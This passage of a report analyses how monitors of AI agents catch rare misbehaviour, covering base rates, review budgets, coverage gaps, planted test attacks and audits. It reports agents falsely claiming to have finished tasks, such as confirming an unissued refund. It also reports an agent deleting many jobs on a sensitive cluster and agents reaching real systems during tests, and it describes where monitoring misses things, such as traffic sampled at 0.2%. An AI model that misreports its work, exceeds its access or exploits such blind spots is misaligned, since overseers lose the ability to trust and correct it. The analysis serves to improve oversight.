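Training a small model to recognise one kind of misbehaviour worked very well, but only for that kind. After Yang and colleagues trained it on insecure code, its miss rate on similar code fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But it then missed 86% of the coding answers that exploited loopholes. This is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to catch rare behaviour, because the next case may be unlike any in the training data. If 1 response in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 in 300 alarms would be real,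 even if the monitor missed nothing and kept its 3% false-alarm rate.

However, the false alarm rates may not hold in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues took their harmless examples from tasks chosen because misbehaviour was possible, whereas much of what an agent does is routine and contains little for a monitor to flag. Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions is a better guide to false alarms, though it covers only one company's employees.

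*PreAct-Bench* (2026) adjusts for rarity. Its monitors read the early steps of a trajectory, all of which look acceptable, and predict whether the agent will later do something unethical. The researchers calculated precision, the share of alarms that are true, as if 8% of trajectories were unethical. They called a monitor informative if its precision was at least 70% and it missed at most 25% of unethical trajectories. None of the seven models in the main comparison met both criteria. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of unethical trajectories. Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but about two thirds of its alarms were false.

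The 8% comes from studies of how often people send chatbots malicious requests. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave, but it was the closest substitute they could find. It is 800 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed here. A monitor that only just met both of the researchers' thresholds would have a false alarm rate of about 2.8%, and at 1 in 10,000 only about one in 370 of its alarms would be true. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision on the benchmark, but the benchmark has only about 500 ethical trajectories. By the rule of three, the model's false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and its precision at 1 in 10,000 as low as about 1%.

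Many benchmarks summarise performance with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate. F1 depends heavily on how common harmful cases are. A monitor with a 90% hit rate and 1% false alarms scores 0.94 when half the cases are harmful, but 0.02 when 1 in 10,000 is. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and report the hit rate each monitor achieves while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless sessions. That makes monitors easier to compare, but the limit is far too generous for real use because a company with 10 million sessions could have to review nearly a million false alarms.

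### Working within a review budget

A company can judge a monitor by how many harmful cases it finds among the number that staff have time to read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared monitors this way on agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't, such as an airline agent that confirms a refund it never issued. Simple statistical detectors, which counted words or the agent's calls to other software, found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language model for the same number of flags. The language models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done, much as people believe a familiar voice.

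This success may not extend to rarer misbehaviour. Advani's customer-service data contained 616 false claims among 9,876 trajectories, or about 6%, which was enough to train a detector. A company worried about sabotage may have no real examples of it to train on. The language models Advani tested were also older.

Independent checks may work better than any detector when misaligned behaviour is rare. In airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the agents' failures came with a false claim of success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures did. Telecom was the only one of the three task types with such a customer, so the difference could have another cause. Still, a program that looks up a refund in the database doesn't need to judge how convincing the agent sounds.

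Anthropic's researchers can review about 50 trajectories a week from its internal agents. According to Rud.is, two monitors scan the company's traffic, another automated stage removes false alarms, and researchers receive the rest. Suppose the monitors scanned a million trajectories a week and 100 were harmful. Reviewers could find at most half of the harmful ones. For half of their 50 cases to be real, the automated stages could let through only about 25 of the harmless trajectories, or 0.0025%.

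Reviewers who always read the 50 most suspicious trajectories, like the finance team that calls back the oddest request each day, read just as many in a month with little misaligned behaviour. But their threshold for calling a case serious can still rise.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks that look for faults in training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn. One such fault is a loophole that rewards cheating. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. In some cases reviewers rejected a correct flag as a false positive, and the faulty task stayed in use longer than it should have. Rarity is unlikely to be the main reason, since Anthropic found problems in over 10% of the tasks it was using, and overload is more likely. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing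 a flag.

### Sessions the monitor never reads

A monitor can catch only what it reads. The share of harmful sessions that people end up acting on is

coverage × monitor's hit rate × share that later filters keep × share that reviewers recognise

If these were 25%, 90%, 80% and 70%, people would act on about 13% of harmful sessions, even though the monitor's hit rate is 90%.

According to rud.is, the share of output that Anthropic monitored from February to July 2026 varied widely by type of traffic. One monitor checked every output from common agent setups when the model had reasoned at length. The other checked 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other tool-use traffic. Rud.is notes that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate,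 even a perfect monitor had only a 1 in 500 chance of catching a single harmful output.

In another case, an employee whose sessions Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes this second agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

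Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For risky tests of new models, it has added a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm wastes one test run and some of a person's time, which is minor compared with an attack on a real company's computers.

### Planting test cases

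Developers can use planted cases to measure a monitor's hit rate, meaning the share of bad behaviour it catches. This rate cannot be worked out from a clean record. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. A developer can write a thousand of these, enough to measure the hit rate to within two or three percentage points.

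Planted cases give a reliable estimate of a monitor's miss rate only if they resemble real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks but 17% of the real dangerous actions. The two sets contained different kinds of danger, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a company that had tested only the synthetic leaks would have expected about a third as many misses as the classifier made on the real actions.

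OpenAI instead replayed a small set of past situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replays are more realistic than invented attacks, but they cover only behaviour that someone has already discovered. The model also didn't always repeat what it had done before.

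GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. It recommends that companies publish that figure, along with the share of attacks that reviewers then escalate and the time between an attack and its detection. To measure these, a company has to send synthetic attacks through the whole process without telling the reviewers.

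This would also make harmful cases less rare for the reviewers, as planted weapons do for airport screeners. If one of the 50 trajectories they read each week were harmful, adding five planted ones would raise the harmful share from 2% to about 11% and take 10% more of their time. Nobody outside the team would have to be deceived. The planted cases should vary, because the screening experiments found that practice on one kind of target didn't help people find another.

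### Auditing what the monitor let through

A random audit of unflagged sessions can reveal harmful behaviour that nobody thought to include in planted tests, but only if it is fairly common. If auditors read 300 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find nothing harmful, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of unflagged sessions are harmful. This makes the audit useful for checking whether a new monitor is overlooking something widespread.

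Auditing a random sample of unflagged sessions doesn't work for finding a monitor's rare misses. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 17% of the harmful ones. Then about 1 unflagged session in 59,000 is harmful, and auditors would have to read about 176,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes per session, that would take over 29,000 hours.

Auditors do better if they look where harm is more likely. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model first judged every session, and a second model then argued against each verdict of serious misbehaviour. The researchers reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. This removes false alarms without requiring people to review every session, but it can't catch misbehaviour that the first model missed, so the true rates could be higher than the reported 2% or so.

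A narrow search can find rare misaligned behaviour, but it may not find every case. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Anthropic first reviewed 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, looking for agents that had reached real computer systems. It found and disclosed three incidents, about one per 47,000 transcripts. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth. The larger scan was practical only because software could do most of the reading.

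Auditors can combine the two approaches by reading many of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common, and a smaller random sample of the rest. They then weight each group by its size to estimate the total number of misses. The random sample is still necessary because reading only the sessions near the threshold would miss any harmful session that the monitor scored as perfectly safe.
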